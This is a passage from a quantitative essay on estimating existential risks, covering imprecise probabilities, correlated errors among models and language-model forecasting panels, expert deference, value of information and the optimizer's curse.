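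*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* tries to do without a precise figure. It argues that AI deserves urgent attention if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that "we can't be confident humanity would survive". This is a much weaker condition than a 1% risk of extinction. Someone might lack that confidence because she puts the chance of survival at 95%, in which case the risk of extinction from this source is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. Ignorance about the future doesn't settle whether 0.05% is enough to act on, because that depends on how we should make decisions.

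### One probability or several

A forecaster who knows this little might still give a single number, or she might give a set of probabilities, such as every value from 0.01% to 10%. Philosophers call such a set an imprecise probability. She declines to say that any value in it is more credible than another. If the range instead showed how far she expected to change her mind, she would have a weight for each value and could calculate an average.

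The best argument for a single probability is that using a set of probabilities can lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose a bookmaker offers someone two bets on whether a law will pass. One wins her £12 if it passes and loses her £10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Together they earn her £2 whatever happens. Anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them. But if her set runs from 20% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other, so she may refuse both. A defender of sets can answer that she would accept both bets if she saw them together, though in practice such offers often come one at a time.

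The best argument for reporting a set is that a single number may depend almost entirely on weights that nobody can justify. To get one figure from the terrorism table, an analyst has to decide how much weight to give each slope. If she gives 1% to the slope of 1.5, the average is at least 0.25%. If she gives it 0.01%, that slope contributes only 0.0025%. Both contributions far exceed what the slopes from 2.3 to 3 add, so the estimate depends mostly on the weight she gave the least plausible slope.

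Clauset and Woodard made a similar choice on a smaller scale. They reported the separate estimates from their three curves for an attack like the one on New York, which were 11%, 19% and 30%, instead of averaging them to about 20%. They were concerned that an average would hide their uncertainty about the shape of the curve and make the result look more precise than it was.

Evidence can change the probabilities in a set without narrowing the set. Suppose the set contains 1% and 0.0001%, and researchers discover something that is ten times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the values rise to about 9% and 0.001%, so the larger is still about 9,000 times the smaller, compared with 10,000 times before. Two forecasters who started at those values would agree about what the discovery meant, but their estimates would still differ by almost as large a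 factor.

Sets of probabilities also have a precision problem. Someone who says "0.01% to 10%" should be able to explain why she didn't start at 0.005%. If she avoids the question by including every value between 0 and 100%, no ordinary evidence can change her answer, because the set always includes starting values so extreme that the evidence barely moves them. Kutej and Rass's point about ignorance also applies to ranges, since a person who doesn't know the possible outcomes may be no better able to give a range than a single number.

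Whether to report a single probability or a set of probabilities should probably depend on where the weights come from. For an asteroid, observations provide them, and a single probability leaves out very little. For AI, a set shows more clearly that the weights are missing. Using single probabilities for some risks and sets for others makes the risks awkward to compare. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists how to compare risks with different amounts of evidence among the questions that existential risk researchers have not yet answered.

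## What agreement between models shows when they share inputs

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models share an input. Suppose five research teams model how a nuclear war would affect harvests, and all five conclude that most survivors would starve. If every team took its figure for the smoke from burning cities from the same earlier study, a mistake in that study would push all five results in the same direction, even though the models treat winds, rainfall and crops differently.

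Robustness analysis means checking whether a result persists when the model changes. People who use it often also claim that a result is better supported when several models produce it than when only one does. This matters for existential risk because nobody can check most of the estimates against events, so readers have little besides agreement to judge them by.

### The dispute about robustness

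The best-known defence of the practice is *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Every model of a living population simplifies, so a result from any one model may come from its simplifications and not from nature. Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications and keeping the results they share. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, he used three models to support the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. Only one of the three specified how the species inherited its traits.

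Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, asked what follows when several models give the same result. If we know that one of the models is true, we can deduce that the result is true. If we know that all the models are false, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence for the result. Usually we don't know whether any of them is true, and Orzack and Sober saw no general reason why agreement should make the result more probable in that case. The models may agree because of a shared feature that has nothing to do with the world. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, reports their conclusion that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

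Part of the disagreement is about how much Levins was claiming. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* points out that Levins was not offering a method that guarantees true results. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* defends the stronger claim that robustness analysis in evolutionary genetics comes close enough to confirming a result. In a later review of the debate, Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen report that defenders accept agreement between models as evidence only under strict conditions, while critics mostly object that the models aren't independent.

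The philosopher Margherita Harris lists Michael Weisberg among the defenders. His main example is a result about predators and prey that the mathematician Vito Volterra found in the 1920s. If people kill both at the same rate, for instance with a pesticide that poisons insects and the spiders that eat them, the share of prey rises. The result holds in many versions of the model, including some in which the prey can also run out of space. Weisberg looks for the structure these versions share, and finds that in each one predators multiply by eating prey and prey die by being eaten. He then states that where this structure exists and nothing else interferes, the pesticide will favour the prey. Agreement between the models supports this conditional claim, but only observation can show whether a particular field has that structure.

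Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) considers whether agreement between models shows that a prediction is probably true, that scientists should be much more confident in it, or that their evidence for it is more secure against the discovery of a mistake. She worked out what each conclusion would require and could not establish any of them for the climate models of the time. Her result does not apply to the other evidence for climate change, such as basic physics and temperature records.

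Jonah Schupbach argued in 2018 that a new model or experiment adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation for the agreement so far. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, and one possible explanation was that they were alive. He ruled this out by looking at powdered glass and rock, which jiggled too. Looking at pollen from a hundred more plants would not have ruled it out. For the five famine models, the rival explanation is that they share a smoke figure. A sixth model that treats rainfall differently but uses the same smoke figure would not rule that out.

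### A stable result and a true one

Agreement between the famine models can support the conclusion that, given the inputs, the result does not depend on the structure of the model. It can also support the conclusion that the result is true, but only if the inputs are right.

Shared inputs help with the first conclusion. If five teams use the same smoke figure and get different results, the difference must come from their models. If they had also used different smoke figures, they could not easily tell whether the models or the figures were responsible. Teams that want to compare their models therefore have a good reason to agree on inputs beforehand.

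Shared inputs can make the evidence for the second conclusion look much stronger than it is. Suppose a reader thinks famine on this scale has a 10% chance of following a nuclear war, and that a model is three times as likely to predict it if it would happen than if it would not. If the five models' errors are independent, five predictions of famine multiply her odds by 3⁵, or 243, and her probability rises to 96%. But if the smoke figure determines all five predictions, four of them add no evidence, so her odds only triple and her probability rises to 25%.

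The multiplication of flaw rates for separate safety arguments, described earlier, fails for the same reason if the arguments share an assumption.

### What a shared error does to an average

The effect on an average is easy to calculate. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, an error of 1 means that an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. Let *b* be the best estimate that the available evidence could support. Model *i* misses it by a shared error *s*, which is the same for every model, and by its own error *eᵢ*:

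estimate *i* = *b* + *s* + *eᵢ*

Averaging *n* models gives

average − *b* = *s* + (*e₁* + *e₂* + … + *eₙ*) / *n*

The models' own errors partly cancel, but *s* appears in full however many models there are. If the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to one another, then

variance of the average = var(*s*) + var(*e*) / *n*

Suppose that, on a base-10 log scale, the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 and each model's own error has a standard deviation of 0.5. With five models, the variance of the average is 1 + 0.25/5 = 1.05, so its standard deviation is about 1.02. The average is typically wrong by a factor of about 10.6.

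An analyst who sees only the five estimates would think their average was much more accurate than it is. Because *s* moves all five by the same amount, it doesn't change the distances between them, and their spread reflects only the 0.5. From that spread, the analyst would calculate a standard deviation of 0.5/√5, or 0.22, for the average, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7.

Statisticians can also express the loss as an effective number of models, meaning how many independent models would give an equally precise average. Suppose every estimate has the same variance *v*, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of the average contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of size *rv*, all divided by *n*²:

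variance of the average = *v* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

Independent models would give *v* divided by their number, so

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

In the example, the shared part accounts for 1 of the total variance of 1.25, so *r* is 0.8 and the effective number is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 that the benefit of adding dependent sources is limited. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*.

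| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 20 models | No limit on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When models have a correlation of 0.8, going from five to twenty adds almost no information. Two models with a correlation of 0.2 provide more information than those twenty, because they count as 1.7 independent models.

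The formula assumes that the models are equally good and equally correlated, which is rarely exactly true. It also needs a value for *r*, which researchers can measure on questions with known answers, but there are no past human extinctions on which to compare the models' mistakes. An analyst has to judge the size of the shared error from other evidence, such as how wrong similar inputs have been before.

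### Families of climate models

Climate scientists have studied shared ancestry among models more directly than most other researchers have. In the 2011 paper *Climate model genealogy*, David Masson and Reto Knutti grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperatures and rainfall were. Models from the same institution produced similar results, as did successive versions of the same model and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component. Masson and Knutti concluded that researchers aren't justified in treating the models in such a collection as independent.

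Counting related models separately can distort a simple average. Suppose one institution submits six versions of its model, all predicting 2.5°C of warming, and two other institutions submit one model each, both predicting 4°C. The average across the eight models is 2.9°C, but the average across the three institutions is 3.5°C. The first figure depends on how many versions one institution chose to submit, which is not evidence about the climate. The second figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because the institution with six versions may have the best model, and all three institutions could share a mistake in the underlying science.

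Masson and Knutti also found that simulations made by changing the parameters of a single model grouped together, apart from models with a different structure. Rerunning one model thousands of times with different settings is therefore a poor substitute for building a second one. The same limit applies to Bates's 5,000 simulated values for AI risk, which all came from one chain of steps and so can't show whether that chain was right.

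### One record of survival

Estimates of natural extinction risk agree unusually well, partly because many of them use the same fact. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, from 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall started from the observation that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant probability *μ* of ending humanity each year, then

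chance of surviving *T* years = (1 − *μ*)ᵀ ≈ e^(−*μT*)

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the rate is probably below that too.

A Bayesian method gives the same bound. Someone who began by treating every yearly rate as equally likely, and then learned that *Homo sapiens* had survived for 200,000 years, would be 90% sure that the yearly risk was below 1 in 87,000. The two methods rest on different ideas of probability, but their agreement is no reason to be more confident in the number, because both solve e^(−200,000*μ*) = 0.1. If archaeologists dated the first *Homo sapiens* to 300,000 years ago, both bounds would fall to about 1 in 130,000.

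Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also ran the calculation on the much longer survival of the whole genus *Homo* and got a probable upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. This only partly tests whether the first result depended on a short record, because the history of *Homo sapiens* is the last part of the history of the genus, and the anthropic shadow could distort both records. The researchers examined this bias and found that it was unlikely to affect the bounds much.

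Evidence about other species is more independent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that their bounds on the natural extinction risk to humans were consistent with how long mammal species typically last and how often mass extinctions happen. People could have found the fossils behind those figures whatever the natural risk to humans had been. The agreement is good evidence that natural risk is low, because a flaw in the human record would not appear in the records of mammals.

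We can use any of these records to bound today's natural risk only if natural dangers now resemble those of the past. The records provide no comparable bound on dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear weapons or AI.

The genus bound allows a risk of up to about 0.009% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, so the median estimate of 0.004% from both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament is consistent with it. But both groups could read the same research on natural risk, so their identical medians don't count as two separate findings.

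### Risk models fed by the same experts

Risk models for new technologies take much of their input from expert judgement. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to model the damage criminals could do with AI's help. For each kind of attack, the modeller estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Experts supply estimates with ranges, first for a world without AI assistance and then for attackers using AI systems that reach a given score on standard tests. A computer draws thousands of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

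Suppose an analyst builds separate models for ransomware, bank fraud and attacks on power grids, and all three use one panel's estimate that AI will triple the number of capable attackers. If the real increase is only 50%, all three models overstate the damage by a factor of two. These errors don't cancel when the analyst adds the three figures, though they might if three separate panels had supplied the inputs. Running many simulation draws doesn't help either, because all of them come from the range that the one panel gave.

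*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, recommends that researchers maintain several models of the same risk. It says that confidence should increase when models built on different assumptions converge. This is right if the models' inputs differ too. The two approaches the paper compares have quite different structures, since one follows individual attack scenarios step by step and the other uses a network of linked probabilities. But both need experts to estimate quantities for which there is little data. If the same few specialists advised both teams, the two models' results could agree because they rely on the same people's estimates.

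The workshop also considered building models from standard parts, such as a common list of the steps in an attack. That would save work and make the results easier to compare, but a step missing from the list would be missing from every model that used it. Jackson and colleagues note that someone would need to maintain the standard parts. An independent team that starts without them would also be useful.

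### Panels of language models

Researchers now use language models, the systems behind chatbots, as substitutes for expert panels. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave a single language model five roles, such as a malware analyst or a threat intelligence officer. Each simulated expert made an estimate and explained it, and another copy of the model summarised the answers before a second round. They tested the method by asking the simulated panels to predict how well AI agents had done on three sets of computer security tasks. With the two leading models they used, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98.

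The panels' spread was much less reliable than their averages. In a replication of a human study of ransomware, simulated experts on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, but by only 0.5 points after seeing the summary. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the same role to different models, the answers differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after the summary. Someone who saw only one panel's final answers would therefore see a spread about a ninth as large as the spread between models. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread within a panel only partly tracks uncertainty, and that first-round spread and disagreement between models are better signals. Human panels also converged after feedback.

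Different models can make the same mistake if they get the same briefing. The briefing for one ransomware question included two figures, that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid when a victim does pay. Two panels of five simulated experts, run on models from competing companies, answered it, and four experts on each panel multiplied the figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the written reasons. When they clarified the question and ran it again, the estimates moved much closer to those of the human experts.

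They also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the panels on both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, while the human experts had given 120. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer to the truth, but the match between the two models is weak evidence against the human figure, because both learned from much the same published literature.

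Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models are wrong together by asking them to judge which of two answers was better and comparing their verdicts with trusted labels. Among ten judges built from small models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right more often, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error nearly eight times as often as independent judges would have.

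Models from different companies can share blind spots. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more correlation between models from the same company, but it also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed.

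Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote those that were right.

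A more independent panel isn't always more accurate, though. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small models to six leading ones. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random error, and a panel of independent but poor judges can still do worse than one good judge.

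Evidence of shared error is harder to interpret for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the models as a single oracle with noise. At that correlation, three models would be about as informative as 1.2 independent ones.

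That figure overstates how alike the models' reasoning was. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), which is the same for every model. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people independently choose their forecasts at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts add 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. Some of the models' shared error therefore comes from the unpredictability of the events.

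All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. This is Spiro's clearest evidence of a shared mistake. Combining the models would still leave an overestimate of 11 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied the panel method to catastrophe. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is the project that Harford called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO takes the median of forecasts from four leading models, two made by OpenAI and two by Anthropic. In September 2026 it put the chance that AI would cause the death of at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. (Harford's lower figure for 2050 came later, and AIRO runs weekly, so its forecasts may have changed.)

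The four models' forecasts for 2050 ran from 1.5% to 7.5%. That range can't serve as a margin of error because it leaves out any error that the models share. If their errors had the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found on a different task, the four models would count as about 1.5 independent models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) includes only one model from each family, which gives it some protection against copies. Each model chooses its own web searches and lists the main sources it used. Separate searches could lead the models to different evidence, or all four could find the same few expert surveys. The institute could check this by counting how many of the listed sources overlap.

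The best argument for taking AIRO seriously is that AI forecasters are now very accurate on ordinary questions. The institute reports that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less ordinary questions. The earlier doubt about superforecasters also applies to the models, because all four could share an error that affects only forecasts of unprecedented events.

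AIRO's 6% for 2050 is three times the 2% that the institute's expert panel gave when asked a similar question a few months earlier. Even if the two had matched, the match would not have been independent confirmation, because language models learn from what people write and AIRO's models can look up what experts think. Spiro found that the errors people made before ChatGPT followed a similar pattern across topics to the language models' errors, which suggests that the models may have inherited some human biases. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covered only five broad topics.

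### Experts who defer to one another

Human experts can also share an input, such as a well-known person's estimate. titotal imagines a prominent researcher who writes a report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, and suggests a 5% chance of doom. A few colleagues read the report and give similar figures. Others then see several respected people giving estimates near 5% and adopt that figure, until it looks like a consensus. If the first researcher had written 0.1%, the consensus might have formed around that figure instead.

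Deference narrows the spread of answers without necessarily making them more accurate. Suppose each of ten experts would give an independent estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of ten, a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. They also know of a famous estimate, and each gives it a weight *w* when answering:

answer = *w* × famous estimate + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

Both estimates here are logarithms. The average includes *w* times the famous estimate's error, no matter how many experts there are. The table compares how accurate the average seems, judging by the spread of the ten answers, with how accurate it is.

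| Weight on the famous estimate | Typical error of the famous estimate | Error that the spread suggests | Real error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 2.1 |
| 70% | Factor of 10 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 5.1 |
| 70% | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.5 |

In the second row, deferring to the famous estimate makes the experts agree more closely but makes their average less accurate. In the third row, deferring makes the average more accurate because the famous estimate was good. The answers are equally spread out in both rows, so a reader can't tell from the spread whether the experts were right to defer.

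Collecting answers before a discussion, as the 2022 tournament did, prevents some of this, but it doesn't remove the influence of what people had already read. An organiser could ask respondents which published estimates they remember, and compare the answers of those who remember none with the rest. She could also randomly give half of a panel a briefing that mentions an estimate of 5% and the other half the same briefing without the estimate. If the two medians are far apart, she has measured an effect of mentioning the estimate that she couldn't have seen in either half's answers alone.

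### Finding and testing shared inputs

An analyst can find shared inputs by tracing every important number and assumption in each model to its origin. Five papers may cite five different sources for a figure on smoke from burning cities, but the figure in all five sources may come from one old experiment. The analyst should check people as well as data, because two models with no citations in common may have had the same adviser. These checks mostly take reading, so ignorance of what the models share is usually avoidable.

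The next step is to replace a shared input with one from a separate source. For the famine models, this could be a new estimate of smoke based on measurements of large forest fires. Lorenz and Fritz did something similar when they reran one of their sea-level panels with observations published after the original human study. The panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%. The size of the change matters more than whether the estimates change at all, and a fall of a quarter is small compared with the twofold gap between the machine and human estimates for 2050.

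If there is no substitute for the shared input, the analyst can vary it across its plausible range in every model at once. Changing it in one model at a time understates its importance. Suppose the risk in each of the five famine models is proportional to the smoke. Increasing the smoke tenfold in one model raises the geometric mean of the five estimates by a factor of only 1.6, but increasing it tenfold in all five raises the mean by a factor of ten.

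The table shows hypothetical results for three of the models, as the probability that a large nuclear war would lead to human extinction.

| Model | Low smoke | Middle value | High smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| B | 0.05% | 0.4% | 3% |
| C | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |

If all three teams used the middle value for smoke, a reader would see estimates between 0.1% and 0.4% and might think the question nearly settled. But varying the smoke changes each model's estimate by a factor of 60 to 200. Money would therefore be better spent on improving the smoke estimate than on building another climate model. If nobody can improve that estimate before the decision, most of this uncertainty is irreducible, however closely the models agree.

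AIRO already varies one assumption in all its models: the pace of AI progress over the next six months. Assuming faster progress, at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, raised the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take the headline from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The increase shows how the models connect AI progress with danger, but that connection could be a mistake they share.

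If two inputs are likely to be wrong together, a model should vary them together. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with 10 parameters has 45 pairs of parameters, and that most current risk models treat parameters as independent. They think this is rarely justified for AI, since a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Estimating 45 correlations from scarce data would add new guesses, so they see this as a reason to keep models small.

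After varying the shared inputs, the analyst can report which conclusions still hold. In the smoke example, "the risk is below 1%" doesn't hold, because all three models give a risk above 1% when smoke is high. A comparison between policies may hold even when the probabilities change. Suppose that in every model, storing food would cut the risk by half and building shelters would cut it by a tenth, whatever the amount of smoke. Storing food is then the better policy in all nine cells of the table. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about models that give different estimates of the expected damage but rank policies in the same order.

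An error shared by all the models cancels in a comparison of two policies that it affects equally, but not when a funder compares nuclear war with AI, because a mistake about the amount of smoke from a nuclear war changes only the nuclear estimate. Nuclear war may rank as less dangerous than AI in every model if they all use a low value for smoke, and as more dangerous if they all use a high one. So the funder can't determine which threat is greater from the models' agreement at any one level of smoke.

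## Whether decisions should treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently

Suppose a government can spend £1 million on protection that would prevent a loss of £100 million. It thinks the risk of the loss is either 0.1% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely, so its overall probability is 5.05%. Without protection it expects to lose £5.05 million, so it should buy the protection. It should do the same if it knew the risk was exactly 5.05%. If this example is typical, a decision depends only on the average probability and not on the source of the uncertainty.

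### The case for ignoring the difference

The argument assumes that people should maximise expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, considered someone who is unsure of the probability that a nuclear power plant will fail. If she must decide without further information, consistency requires her to use the mean of the values she thinks possible, not the median. Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, wrote that at a basic level "uncertainty is uncertainty", but accepted that separating its types has practical uses in modelling. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, argues that utilitarians don't need to distinguish risk from ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities.

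The argument is correct for a single event when nobody can learn more before deciding. When several events share an unknown risk, the average risk is not enough, as with repeated tosses of the bent coin. Suppose the government owns two plants of the same design, and either both have a 0.1% risk of failure or both have a 10% risk. If one plant fails, the probability that the other will fail should rise to 9.9%, because the first failure is strong evidence for the higher risk.

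Over a long future, averaging the possible risks before calculating the chance of survival can greatly underestimate that chance. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that a 0.001% risk of extinction in every thousand years would leave humanity a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. If the risk is equally likely to be that high or a hundred times smaller, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 45%, but averaging the two risks first would give 0.6%. Decision-makers can still maximise expected value, as long as they average the chances of survival instead of the risks.

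### What it is worth to find out

The government in the first example may also be able to learn which risk it faces. If the risk turned out to be 10%, it would buy the protection for £1 million. If it turned out to be 0.1%, it would go without and expect to lose only £100,000. In millions of pounds,

value of learning the risk = 1 − (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45

The government should therefore pay up to £450,000 for research that would settle the question, but nothing if no research could settle it before the decision. Its headline estimate is 5.05% in both cases, so two threats with the same estimate can justify the same level of protection but very different spending on research.

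Research is valuable only if it could change the decision, so its value also depends on the price of protection.

| Cost of protection | Best choice without research | Value of learning the risk |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | Buy | Nothing |
| £1 million | Buy | £450,000 |
| £5 million | Buy | £2.45 million |
| £9 million | Don't buy | £500,000 |
| £20 million | Don't buy | Nothing |

Imperfect research can be worth much less than these figures. Suppose a study would identify the right risk 80% of the time. If it indicated the lower risk, the government would still put the chance of a 10% risk at 20%, and would expect to lose £2.08 million without protection. It would therefore buy the protection whatever the study found, and the study would be worthless. A study that was right 95% of the time would be worth about £200,000.

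A government that knew whether the disaster would happen would buy protection only when it needed it, saving £949,500 on average. About £500,000 of that saving comes from knowing how chance will turn out, which no study of the risk can provide.

Spending can still reduce the harm from irreducible uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. Testing can show how often this happens, but not whether today's alarm is false. Someone who has to act on today's alarm needs a more reliable detector, or a second one that works differently.

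The best attempt to measure the value of information about extinction comes from McCaslin and colleagues, who asked eight superforecasters how much the answers to various questions would change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. A question's score depends on how far each answer would move a forecaster's estimate and how likely she thinks that answer is. The top question, which scored 6.34% of the maximum possible, was whether AI will have caused deaths on a large scale by 2050 and met an ineffectual response. The next, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems will have taken away basic freedoms from many people in some country by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year.

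These scores suggest that no single question would resolve much of the uncertainty, but they come from a panel of only eight people and measure changes of belief, which may not change any decision. The most informative answer might also come in 2050, after many people had died and too late for most decisions about prevention.

### The optimizer's curse

Expected-value reasoning also requires unbiased estimates, but even when each estimate is unbiased, the highest of them tends to be too high. Suppose a funder compares three projects that are all worth exactly zero, and her estimate of each has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If she picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 0.85, so she should expect to be disappointed. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

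The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best project 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54 on average. When they are three standard deviations apart, she picks the best project 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. A simulation error had made the first overestimate 0.22 in the original.

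As Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains, the funder may still be making the best choice she can. Her mistake is to expect too much from it, which matters if she uses the inflated figure to decide how much to spend or to compare her choice with an option outside the ranking.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what is known about similar options. In the simplest case, where true values and errors both follow bell curves,

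corrected estimate = average + *w* × (estimate − average)

*w* = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of the error)

Suppose projects of a certain kind save 10 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Project A has an estimate of 20 lives and a typical error of 4, so *w* is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is 12. Project B has an estimate of 14 and a typical error of 1, so *w* is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 13.2. The funder should choose B, although A's original estimate was higher. If both estimates had the same typical error, the correction would lower them without changing their order.

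This is consistent with Howard, because the corrected estimate is the mean he says people should use. But the funder can't calculate it without knowing how noisy each original estimate was. So even someone who cares only about expected value needs to know how much of a published figure may be error.

### A model of existential risk rankings

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applies the curse to lists of threats to humanity. The model has three main assumptions:

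- A researcher considers 100 threats, including those she dismisses after a quick calculation.
- Their true probabilities follow a power law that starts at 1 in 10 million, and threats at least ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common.
- About two-thirds of her estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth, and she is as likely to guess too high as too low.

A computer draws the true probabilities and the errors, picks the threat with the highest estimate, and repeats this several thousand times. The highest estimate is typically around 1%, and the median overestimate of that threat's true probability is a factor of 60,000. These results depend heavily on the assumptions.

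| Change to the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| None | 60,000 times |
| 10 threats | About 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | About 1 million times |
| More very dangerous threats, and a typical error of a factor of 30 | More than 100 times |

titotal also divided the threats into 50 "grounded" ones, with a typical error of a factor of ten, and 50 "speculative" ones, with a typical error of a factor of 100. In the median case, the top speculative threat appeared 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was really a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. titotal concludes that someone who shared those estimates, and thought the one for AI much less certain, could reasonably consider nuclear war the greater danger.

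One commenter on the essay objected that the choice of parameters explains the result, because the true probabilities in the model span about two orders of magnitude and the errors span about eight. In reply, titotal gave the settings in the last row of the table, which in one run produced true probabilities spanning seven orders of magnitude. Another commenter pointed out that researchers in the model never revise their estimates as evidence comes in, and argued that many people independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone had ranked it.

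titotal had partly anticipated this in the essay, which suggests that an early overestimate of the risk from AI spread through a close-knit community. That would be a shared input of the kind that makes agreement between models misleading. But it is a claim about history, and the simulation can't support it. titotal also accepts that the model has no easy test, that correlated errors would probably weaken the curse, and that the power law is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

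The result depends mostly on the power law. Under the model's assumptions, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more. Readers who accept this figure should distrust any estimate of 1% even before seeing the simulation, and the simulation gives no reason for readers who think dangerous technologies are more common to change their minds.

The factor of 60,000 is also a median, and a decision should depend on the mean. In titotal's model, for a threat with an estimated probability of 1%, the median of the possible true probabilities is about 1 in 3 million. The mean is about 1 in 85,000, because there is a small chance that the threat is very dangerous. The estimate would still be about 850 times too high for someone maximising expected value, but that is a much smaller correction than the essay's title suggests.

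### Aversion to ambiguity

Some people reject expected value when they don't know the probabilities. The classic case is a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In one later version, an urn holds 120 balls: 40 black and 80 red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather win £10 if a ball drawn at random is black than if it is red. But they would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies black is more likely than red and the second implies the reverse.

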